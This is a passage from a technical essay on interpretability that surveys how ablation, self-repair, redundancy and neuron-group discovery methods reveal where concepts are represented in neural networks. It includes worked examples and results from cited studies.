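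Deleting many of these heads together sometimes did harm. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. The association also doesn't establish why the heads became idle. A head might rely on the marker because earlier layers have already done the necessary processing, or because Pre-LN has made the head's contribution too small to be useful. Measuring the same heads in Pre-LN and KEEL models trained on the same text would help distinguish between these explanations.

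## Why can a network keep working without a part it uses?

Deleting a single attention head from a language model often barely changes the model's answers, even if the head was doing something useful. Another part may already carry the same information, as with the copied cat neurons. Or a later part may change its output once the head is gone and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

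We can't tell a redundant copy from self-repair by the final answer alone, but we can by recording activity in the rest of the network. If neuron D is a copy of neuron C, switching off C leaves D's activation unchanged. In self-repair, deleting a part changes the output of some later part.

### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits from that total. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a part adds to a token's logit by itself, which is the part's direct effect. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the part and the later layers' outputs change in response.

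Suppose an early layer adds 1 to the logit for "baseball". The table shows two ways the logit could stay the same if we delete that layer, based on a toy model in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023).

| | Early layer | Later layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact network | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, early layer deleted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure, intact network | 1 | −1 | 0 |
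| Erasure, early layer deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With backup, the later layer takes over the early layer's job when the early layer is removed. With erasure, the later layer normally cancels the early layer's output, and stops when that output is removed. In both cases, the early layer has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of zero.

McGrath and colleagues looked for these patterns in a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. Since this replacement could also disrupt later layers, they expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones. The total effects were smaller for most prompts and layers.

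In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lowered the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers had suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, but this model was trained without it.

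### Repair of single attention heads

Whole layers are large parts, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text from the models' training data. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

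Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from normalisation, without any later head or neuron responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

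$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough guide.

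Much of the rest came from a few neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible changed with the text, so a group that explains the repair on one prompt may not explain it on another. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

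### Is it really repair?

The word "repair" suggests that a part starts to help when it detects damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are doing what they always do. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then weakened these core neurons' signal by degrees and measured how much other neurons and directions further on contributed to the verdict. For each of these, the contribution was roughly a straight line:

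$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activations, −1 when they have the activations for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 when they are halfway between. Suppose a later neuron has $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. It contributes −2 normally, −1 at half strength and 0 when the signal is gone. Comparing only the first and last values could suggest that the neuron compensated for the lost signal, when it had only stopped opposing the verdict. If a real backup switched on after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as $\lambda$ fell.

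Sixty-eight of the 81 neurons and directions tested had slopes reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these opposed the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation, because it comes mainly from one task and they chose the 81 neurons and directions for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong".

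*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more complicated result from removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. The heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, while the response of separate backup heads grew. This response did not appear when the retrieval heads' output was removed only from the backup heads' inputs, so the backup heads were apparently also reacting to changes elsewhere in the network.

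Layers also seem to oppose each other often in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that later layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token. But later layers can't always make up for a deleted layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. After some deletions, the prediction got much worse at first and recovered in later layers, but it typically did not recover when the deleted layer was an early one in TabPFN(2.5).

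### Removing neurons in pairs

Duplicate information requires a different test, because a neuron that duplicates another may not change when the other is removed. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed neurons singly and in pairs from a small network that classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing the most important of the 20 neurons in its first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing any one of four others did little harm.

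Removing some pairs of neurons did more damage than the two single removals combined. For one pair, the network still read more than half of the sixes correctly when either neuron was removed alone, but misread those same sixes when both were removed. Meyes and colleagues interpret such results as redundancy.

That is plausible, but excess damage doesn't prove that two neurons carry the same information. Suppose the score for "six" is 3 points above the runner-up, and two neurons, one detecting the loop and the other the upper stroke, each add 2 points to that score. Losing either neuron leaves a lead of 1 point, and losing both gives the wrong answer. The neurons detect different things, but the network needs only one of them to answer correctly. Showing duplication would also require comparing what the two neurons respond to. Meyes and colleagues also chose pairs with striking effects,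 so their examples don't show how common such pairs are.

### Sharing out a joint effect

Testing pairs still misses effects that need three or more neurons, such as the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, any three of which the model could lose. Shapley values, which come from game theory, take sets of every size into account. Imagine that all the neurons start switched off and come on one at a time in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average improvement when its turn comes. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, write it as

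$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ neurons and $V(S)$ is the network's performance with only the neurons in $S$ switched on.

Switching on the first of the two copied cat neurons raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and switching on the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 25 percentage points, half of their joint contribution. Scoring each neuron by removing it alone would give both a score of zero.

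Shapley values don't show whether a network can lose a particular neuron without harm, though. In the exclusive-or network, the first neuron to come on adds nothing and the second adds 50 points, so P and Q also get 25 points each. Removing either P or Q harms the network, while removing one of the copies does not. Telling the two pairs apart therefore still requires removing neurons one at a time.

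The other drawback is the amount of computation, since $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. For Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 channels, that number is more than 5,000 digits long. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders of the channels. They skipped the parts of each order in which too few channels were on for the network to work, and kept sampling only the channels whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Each shortcut saved about nine-tenths of the computation.

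When the ten channels with the highest values were fixed at their averages, Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Fixing twenty random channels in the same way made no difference. This is strong evidence that neurons differ in importance, because twenty channels are only about 0.1% of the network.

### When ablation exaggerates importance

Redundancy and self-repair can make an important part look unimportant. Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is, when the value that replaces the part's output gives later layers misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the part carried.

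Suppose a neuron has activation 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, and the two kinds are equally common.

| Replacement | Value | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A stronger signal for "false" than any real statement produces |
| Mean | 3 | A signal for neither answer, but a value the neuron never normally has |
| Activation on another input | 2 or 4 | A familiar value that is wrong half of the time |

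On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting this neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -3$ for a true statement, which is three times as far from neutral as substituting the false value. For a false statement it gives $\lambda = 3$, which strengthens the correct signal. This "deletion" therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the true half of the statements and towards the right answer on the false half.

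Using the activation from another input also creates a mismatch, because the rest of the network is still processing the original input. The resulting combination of values may not normally occur in the network, even though each value does.

Li and Janson propose replacing a part's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\Big]$$

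Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction for input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its prediction with the part fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Fixing the part at any constant removes its information about the input, so if zero does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using an activation from another input, and 33% as much as using the mean. Most of the damage measured in the usual ways was therefore spoofing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since used optimised constants.

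The choice between zeros and means can also change which parts an explanation includes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for small sets of parts that could perform a task with everything else ablated. Ablating with zeros required larger sets than ablating with means.

Setting a neuron's output to zero is sometimes the right test, and it doesn't always exaggerate the neuron's importance. Deleting a neuron to save memory leaves later layers with zero in its place, unless someone adds its average contribution to their biases. In one of Rushing and Nanda's tests, zeroing a head that supported the right token could raise that token's logit, because normalisation enlarged everything else. For explaining concepts, it is usually better to replace the output with its mean or its value on another input. As *Transformer Circuit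 Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, both methods remove only information that varies between the chosen inputs, so they would leave a neuron that is always 5 unchanged.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer that holds a fact is the best place to change it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which restores activations instead of removing them. For the prompt "Paris is located in", the procedure adds noise to the word "Paris" so that the model no longer predicts "France". It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability of "France" recovers.

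They also edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Facts were not easiest to change where tracing located them. The correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

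These figures alone would be weak evidence. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they used other editing methods, measured success differently, or tried to erase or strengthen facts. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

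An edit in one layer may be able to override information that builds up in others. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact on a particular run, while editing depends on which weights can change the answer. Tracing can therefore locate the information correctly and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

Which layers count as "key" may likewise depend on whether the aim is to explain, edit or compress the network. With the copied cat neurons, an explanation should mention both C and D, while an engineer who wants a smaller network can delete one of them. Someone who wants the network to stop reporting cats can raise the threshold in the layer above and leave the layer containing C and D unchanged. Step 2 of the argument relies on layers that matter for explanation, so evidence that a layer is easy to edit or hard to prune supports it only indirectly.

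## Over how many neurons is information spread?

Step 3 of the argument is that several neurons carry a concept, but far fewer than all. Testing this requires counting those neurons, which can be done in more than one way. For the copied cat neurons, one neuron is enough to read the concept, two contain it, and no single neuron is essential to the network.

### How many neurons must someone read together?

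Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, ask how many neurons one has to observe at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct label. If all $n$ neurons in a layer are copies of the label, the number should be 1. If the label is the parity of $n$ independent on-or-off neurons (whether an odd number of them are on), it should be $n$, because any $n-1$ of them give no information about the label. The exclusive-or network is the case $n=2$.

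Ordinary information theory can't quite measure this. For a target $T$ and two neurons $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$I(T:S_1,S_2) - I(T:S_1) - I(T:S_2) = \text{synergy} - \text{redundancy}$$

where $I$ is the information about $T$ in bits. Synergy is information that only both neurons together provide, and redundancy is information that either provides alone. The difference is 1 for the exclusive-or pair and −1 for the copies, but a result of 0 could mean that neither is present or that both are present in equal amounts.

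Ehrlich and colleagues therefore use partial information decomposition, which divides the total into pieces according to which sets of neurons provide them. If piece $\alpha$ contains $\Pi_\alpha$ bits and the smallest set that provides it has $m(\alpha)$ neurons, the representational complexity is

$$C = \frac{1}{I(T:S)}\sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha\, m(\alpha)$$

For example, if single neurons provide two bits and a third bit takes four neurons together, $C$ is (2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 3 = 2.

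The exact values of $C$ depend on which of several rival definitions of redundancy one uses. With the definition Ehrlich and colleagues chose, the parity of two neurons with eight activation levels each scores 1.89 and the parity of three scores 2.83, slightly less than 2 and 3. More strangely, a code that stores four labels as two binary digits and copies each digit into two neurons scores 1.21, although one neuron is enough to read either digit. Small differences in $C$ are therefore hard to interpret.

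Information can be split into 7,579 possible pieces with five neurons and over 7.8 million with six, so the full calculation stops at five. Ehrlich and colleagues built a digit classifier with three layers of five neurons. Across 20 training runs, $C$ fell during training and from each layer to the next. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, $C$ stayed level in two five-neuron layers for about ten passes through the data, then fell close to 1. When the digit network had to output a binary code, $C$ rose briefly and then fell below the output code's value of 1.46. These networks evidently made the label easier to read from few neurons than the task required.

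The fall from layer to layer depends partly on the measure. An alternative measure by Reing and colleagues showed no such order on the same digit network. Wider layers are a bigger problem. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that when groups of $d$ neurons are each treated as a single unit, the true $C$ lies between the bundled score and $d$ times that score. For 500 neurons in five bundles of 100, a bundled score of 1.2 would only show that $C$ is between 1.2 and 120.

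A value near 1 also doesn't distinguish a local code from one in which all the neurons are copies of each other. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest also measuring the average number of places that provide the same piece of information, but leave this for future work.

### When a random sample is enough

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, studied much wider layers. They took image networks trained on ImageNet, picked random neurons from the last layer before the output, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to do a new task using only those neurons. If the layer has $n$ neurons and $f_\delta$ is the smallest number of random ones that keeps a share $\delta$ of the full layer's accuracy on average, the diffused redundancy is

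$$\text{DR} = 1 - \frac{f_\delta}{n}$$

The table converts their results for $\delta$ = 90% into approximate numbers of neurons. Flowers has 102 classes and Pets has 37.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Needed for CIFAR-10 | Needed for CIFAR-100 | Needed for Flowers | Needed for Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
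| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| WideResNet-50 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 | 102 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

The share of neurons needed for CIFAR-10 varies from 5% to 30%, but the number needed is always about 100 to 200. Much of the redundancy therefore seems to come from the layer's width. In a version of ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in this layer, the probe needed over 90% of them.

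Nanda and colleagues report ResNet-50's accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class. The average across classes is 89% with the whole layer, 83% with a random fifth of its neurons, 78% with a random tenth and 37% with a random hundredth, or about 20 neurons. Their summary is slightly more favourable, putting accuracy with a random fifth within 5% of the full layer's. Different random samples of the same size gave very similar results.

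This is the strongest evidence against singling out one group of neurons. There are more than 10²⁸⁰ ways to choose 205 neurons from 2,048. If nearly all of these groups work about equally well, showing that one of them is sufficient reveals very little about its neurons in particular.

But step 3 could still be true, because a random sample can succeed by being large enough to include a neuron from a small group. Suppose that 30 of the layer's 2,048 neurons detect dogs and any one of them is enough. A random tenth of the layer will include at least one of them about 96% of the time, even though more than 98% of the neurons carry no information about dogs.

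The probes also learned new weights for each sample, so their success shows that the information is available, but not that the network's own later layers could work with only those neurons. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) reports a test without such retraining, on models that match pictures with text. Removing random directions from the models' output generally lowered their accuracy on ImageNet, most noticeably in CLIP ViT-L/14, while removing the same number of directions identified as noise did not. One model, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, could benefit slightly from random removal. These results concern directions rather than neurons, but they are a reason not to assume that an arbitrary part of a wide layer can be removed without loss.

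### Which neurons can the network lose?

In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues calculate how probable each mask of switched-off neurons is. If the network has accuracy $p$ with mask $m$, the mask's probability is

$$P(m \mid \text{task, correct}) \propto \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A mask that leaves 95% accuracy is thus 19 times as probable as one that leaves 50%. Adding up the probabilities of all the masks that keep neuron $i$ on gives $q_i$, which is near 1 if the network needs the neuron and near one half if the neuron makes no difference. The entropy

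$$H(q_i) = -q_i\log_2 q_i - (1-q_i)\log_2(1-q_i)$$

is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Nam and colleagues measure how distributed a task is by $n - \sum_i H(q_i)$, so higher entropy means that fewer neurons are relevant. A neuron that does harm when it is on has $q_i$ near 0 and also counts as relevant.

Three pairs of neurons show what this measure counts, if we assume for simplicity that each mask either works perfectly or fails completely.

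| Pair | Masks that work | Probability that each neuron is on | Distributedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | Both on | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One needed, one idle | Needed one on, other on or off | 1 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Copies | Any with at least one on | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0.16 |

The measure is close to a count of the neurons the network can't work without, so copies add almost nothing to it. To detect interactions, Nam and colleagues also compare the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the single-neuron entropies. The copies' joint entropy is 14% below that sum.

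They tested the method on a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals. Its 24 task neurons represent which of 36 kinds of feature to predict, such as an animal's category. The neurons' joint entropy was on average only 4.6% below the sum of their individual entropies, so they acted mostly independently. Many neurons with high activations had low importance. Tasks that the network learned early tended to rely on more neurons.

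Knowing whether one neuron was on removed about 4% of the uncertainty about the task, while knowing the whole mask, the on-or-off settings of all 24 neurons, removed 83%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the network represents tasks with groups of neurons. That seems right for this network, but part of the gap arises because 24 settings can distinguish far more tasks than one can.

Even this small layer has about 16.8 million masks, and the exact calculation took nearly 100 hours of GPU time. A network trained to sample probable masks came close to the exact results with about 1% of the computation. But training this network gets much harder as the number of neurons grows, and the MLP layers of language models have thousands.

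### The best few against a random few

A more practical test is to compare the best $k$ neurons with $k$ random ones:

$$\text{gap}(k) = A_{\text{best}}(k) - A_{\text{random}}(k)$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of a probe that reads only those neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and half of the inputs contain the concept. If $k$ relevant neurons each provide independent evidence of strength $s$, with normally distributed noise, an ideal probe has accuracy $\Phi(s\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses $s = 0.7$ for the group of 20 and $s = 0.1$ for the whole layer.

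| Neurons that carry the concept | Best 1 | Best 20 | Random 20 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 51% | 55% |
| Thirty copies | 100% | 100% | 73% | 98% |
| Twenty, with partial evidence each | 76% | 99.9% | 59% | 80% |
| All 1,000, with weak evidence each | 54% | 67% | 67% | 84% |

If the whole layer carries the concept evenly, there is no gap at any $k$. Partially distributed and local concepts both have a large gap at small $k$, so telling them apart also requires checking whether the single best neuron is enough. In the row of copies, the gap has almost closed with 100 random neurons, even though 970 neurons carry no information about the concept, so the samples must be small.

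The search for the best few neurons is usually called sparse probing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applied it to over 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One of its methods starts with the neurons whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the feature. It then trains a probe on them, drops the neurons with the smallest probe weights, and repeats these two steps until $k$ neurons are left.

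Nanda and colleagues made a comparison similar to best-$k$ against random-$k$ in a ResNet-50 trained so that the first 8 neurons would work well as a group, as would the first 16, the first 32 and so on. The first neurons did better than random ones when there were very few of them, but random samples soon caught up. Because the network was trained to put information in its first neurons, the result is limited evidence about where an ordinary network would put it. It does suggest that a wide layer spreads information around even when training favors concentrating it in the first few neurons.

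For ablation, the gap can be very large, as with the twenty most valuable channels in Inception-v3. This doesn't contradict the results on diffused redundancy, because a network may rely on a few channels even if a newly trained probe could get the same information from many others. To find out how widely a particular concept is spread, one would have to measure both gaps in the same layer. One should also test the best neurons on data that wasn't used to choose them, as Bau and colleagues did for ski resorts.

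### Differences between layers, models and concepts

In the Pythia models, the first quarter of the MLP layers appeared to use much more superposition than the rest. Early layers represented compound words such as "social security" with small combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether a text is Python code. However, a neuron that seems dedicated to one feature may respond to a more general one. For example, a neuron that predicts the names of politicians may respond to anything political, and probing can only detect this if the examples include political text that doesn't name a politician.

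In ResNet-50, random samples of neurons also worked in the middle layers, and accuracy levelled off after fewer neurons in earlier layers. But accuracy in those earlier layers was lower even with all their neurons, so there was less to recover.

Larger Pythia models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but features changed in different ways. Some gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, some split into finer features, and many didn't change. In image networks, Nanda and colleagues found more diffused redundancy after adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, and in vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Dropout had almost no effect on this redundancy at any strength, which is surprising if dropout encourages networks to copy information.

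The number of neurons needed also depends on the concept. When the probe on ResNet-50 used only a random tenth of the neurons, accuracy on cats fell from 80% to 59%, but accuracy on cars fell only from 94% to 87%. Tasks with about 100 classes also needed more neurons than those with 10 or 37.

Models that turn texts into lists of numbers show a similar difference between tasks. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues removed up to half of the numbers at random with little loss in search and classification performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) kept only the first few numbers. For two models, the first eight, 0.2% of the total, were enough to classify texts almost as well as the full lists. Performance on search and on judging similarity declined steadily as the lists got shorter, although one of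 the models lost only about 1.5 points on search when it kept 14% of its numbers.

Coarse distinctions therefore seem to be readable from almost any sample of neurons, while finer ones need more of the layer. Anyone who claims that a particular group of neurons carries a concept should report how well random groups of the same size do, especially if the concept is broad.

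## How are groups of neurons found and tested?

A layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 4 × 10³⁹ groups of 16, which is too many to try, so every method of finding groups needs a shortcut. Some methods work backwards from the network's output, some start from a single picture, and some use only the weights. The groups they find still have to be tested.

### Six checks for a proposed group

Suppose someone claims that 20 neurons in a layer of 1,000 carry the concept "dog". Six checks would test the claim:

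1. Remove the 20 neurons and measure accuracy on dogs.
2. Keep the 20 neurons and remove the other 980.
3. Do the same with many random groups of 20.
4. Look for groups in other layers and test those too.
5. Test the group on pictures that played no part in finding it.
6. Retrain the network from different random weights and search again.

Imagine that the first three checks give these results:

| Network | Accuracy on dogs |
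|---|---|
| Intact | 90% |
| Without the 20 neurons | 40% |
| Without 20 random neurons | 88% |
| With only the 20 neurons | 60% |

Removing the group of 20 neurons lowers performance by 50 points, while removing a random group lowers it by 2, so the network depends on these neurons in particular. But the group alone reaches only 60%, 30 points below the intact network, so an explanation that named only these neurons would be incomplete.

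The 60% should also be compared with the score from 20 random neurons, because random subsets of a wide layer often carry enough information for a task. If they also reached 60%, the result would be little evidence that this group is special. The figure could also be too low because of spoofing, in which replacement values give later layers false information, so fixing the other 980 neurons at their averages is better than setting them to zero.

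A retrained network may use different neurons for the same concept, so the last check has to compare what the two groups of neurons respond to and how much damage removing each group does.

### Working backwards from the output

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, explain how an image classifier recognises a class by building a tree of neuron groups. They start with a trained network and pictures that it assigns to the class, which they cut into about 2,500 overlapping patches of three sizes. The procedure begins at the class's output neuron:

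1. Find the 50 patches that activate the neuron most.
2. In the layer below, find up to 16 "core" neurons whose removal would change this list of patches the most.
3. Sort the 50 patches into clusters, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.
4. Give each core neuron a separate link to each cluster, with a weight.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every core neuron, layer by layer.
6. Within each layer, put core neurons in the same group if they respond to similar clusters of patches, and add up the link weights between groups.

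If $V_a$ is the list of patches for neuron $a$, and $V_a^{\bar S}$ is the list after removing a set $S$ of neurons, the ideal core set is

$$\arg\min_{|S| \le 16} \big|V_a^{\bar S} \cap V_a\big|$$

For example, if 22 of the original 50 patches stay on the list, the overlap is 0.44. A lower overlap is better. Cao and colleagues can't test every set, so they score neurons individually with integrated gradients. This method multiplies a neuron's activation by its average slope as activations rise from zero to their actual values, so it can detect effects that step-wise sensitivity analysis misses.

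A link's weight is its score divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all the core neurons. In a made-up example, neuron $a$ responds to both dog heads and car wheels and has three core neurons.

| Core neuron | Score for dog heads | Weight | Score for car wheels | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Muzzles | 3 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Rims | −1 | −0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |

If ears and muzzles form one group, that group's links add up to 0.9 for dog heads and 0 for car wheels. Using only one link per pair of neurons would mix the two uses of neuron $a$. A core neuron can also belong to several groups, because different clusters of its patches may match different neurons.

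Cao and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet with ImageNet pictures. They first compared the core neurons of 50 target neurons with random sets of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, making 15,000 comparisons per layer. Removing the core neurons changed the list of patches more on average, and the few random sets that had a larger effect did so by a negligible margin. A harder comparison is with the neurons that have the largest weights into the target. In ResNet-50, removing the core neurons changed about 4 more of the 50 patches than removing these high-weight neurons did, but in GoogLeNet it changed less than one more.

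They then removed all the core neurons for each of 50 classes. In GoogLeNet's layer 5a, this reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. Results were less stable with a limit of 4 core neurons per target, and raising the limit from 16 to 20 or 24 made little difference in most layers. In GoogLeNet's layer 5b, however, keeping 50% more neurons improved performance by 25%, so the core neurons there were not quite enough.

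A layer can have many more than 16 core neurons, because the limit of 16 applies to each target neuron. The output neuron has up to 16 core neurons in the layer below it, and each of those can have up to 16 of its own, so the next layer down can have up to 256. The evidence that few neurons suffice is therefore strongest close to the output.

These experiments removed all of a layer's core neurons together, so they didn't test the separate groups. Cao and colleagues tested separate groups in a few examples, including one with pictures that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees. In the last block, the core neurons for "bee" formed three groups, one responding to pink petals, one to green backgrounds and one to bees. Most of the misclassified pictures scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. Removing those two groups changed the predictions from "bee" to other classes, while removing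 random neurons hardly affected them.

The score in this example is the geometric mean of the neurons' activations, each as a share of that neuron's maximum. Activations of 90%, 80% and 70% give a score of 0.80, but if the third falls to 0.1%, the score drops to 0.09. A group therefore scores highly only if all its neurons are active, which helps when each neuron responds to several things.

NeurFlow builds groups of neurons in each layer it covers but does not identify a key layer, so the user decides which one to examine. Cao and colleagues chose the last block for the bee example because it had few groups, though they say the results were consistent across several layers.

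### Starting from one picture

Working backwards from a class finds only what contributes to that class. Other methods start from a picture, which may contain many concepts. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, look for neurons with the same on-or-off state in similar pictures. They count each position in a channel as a separate neuron. The user chooses the layer, the number of similar pictures $k$ and the number of neurons $t$. Then the procedure is:

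1. For each training picture, count the neurons whose state differs from their state for the target picture.
2. Take the $k$ pictures with the fewest differences, including the target.
3. Keep only the neurons that have the same state in all $k$ pictures.
4. Select the $t$ neurons whose states differ most in frequency between these pictures and the rest.

The method outputs a set of $t$ neurons and a Relaxed Decision Region, which contains every picture that matches the on or off states of all $t$ neurons. Suppose neuron A is on in all eight similar pictures but in only 10% of the others, B is on in all eight and in 95% of the others, and C is off in all eight but on in 70% of the others. The differences are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.7, so with $t = 2$ the method selects A and C. The group can therefore include neurons that mark a concept by being off.

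Chang and colleagues tested whether the regions picked out breeds of pet in networks trained only to tell cats from dogs. In three networks, 35.1%, 40.8% and 34.6% of the pictures in a region showed the target's breed. Taking the pictures with the fewest differences gave 30.3%, 32.8% and 32.9%. Selecting neurons added between 2 and 8 points, so most of the success came from the similarity measure. The experiments didn't remove any neurons, so they don't show that the networks used the selected neurons to tell cats from dogs.

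Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a picture too, but they trace connections between neurons by switching neurons off:

1. Find the "root" neurons, whose activations for this picture rank in the top 1% across all pictures.
2. Set one root neuron to zero and measure how much each activation in the next layer falls.
3. Keep the neurons with unusually large falls, provided that the pictures that activate them most overlap enough with those for the root neuron.
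4. Repeat from the new neurons until there are no more connections to follow.

Each root neuron produces one circuit. For a picture of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. The user doesn't have to pick a layer, because a circuit continues through the layers until its connections run out. The method can miss duplicated neurons. It also ignores connections that inhibit the next neuron, whereas step-wise sensitivity analysis can include them.

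Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting neurons to zero in four networks and measuring the average output score, or logit, for 100 pictures. They removed the same number of neurons in each comparison.

| Network | Intact | Circuit neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
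| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

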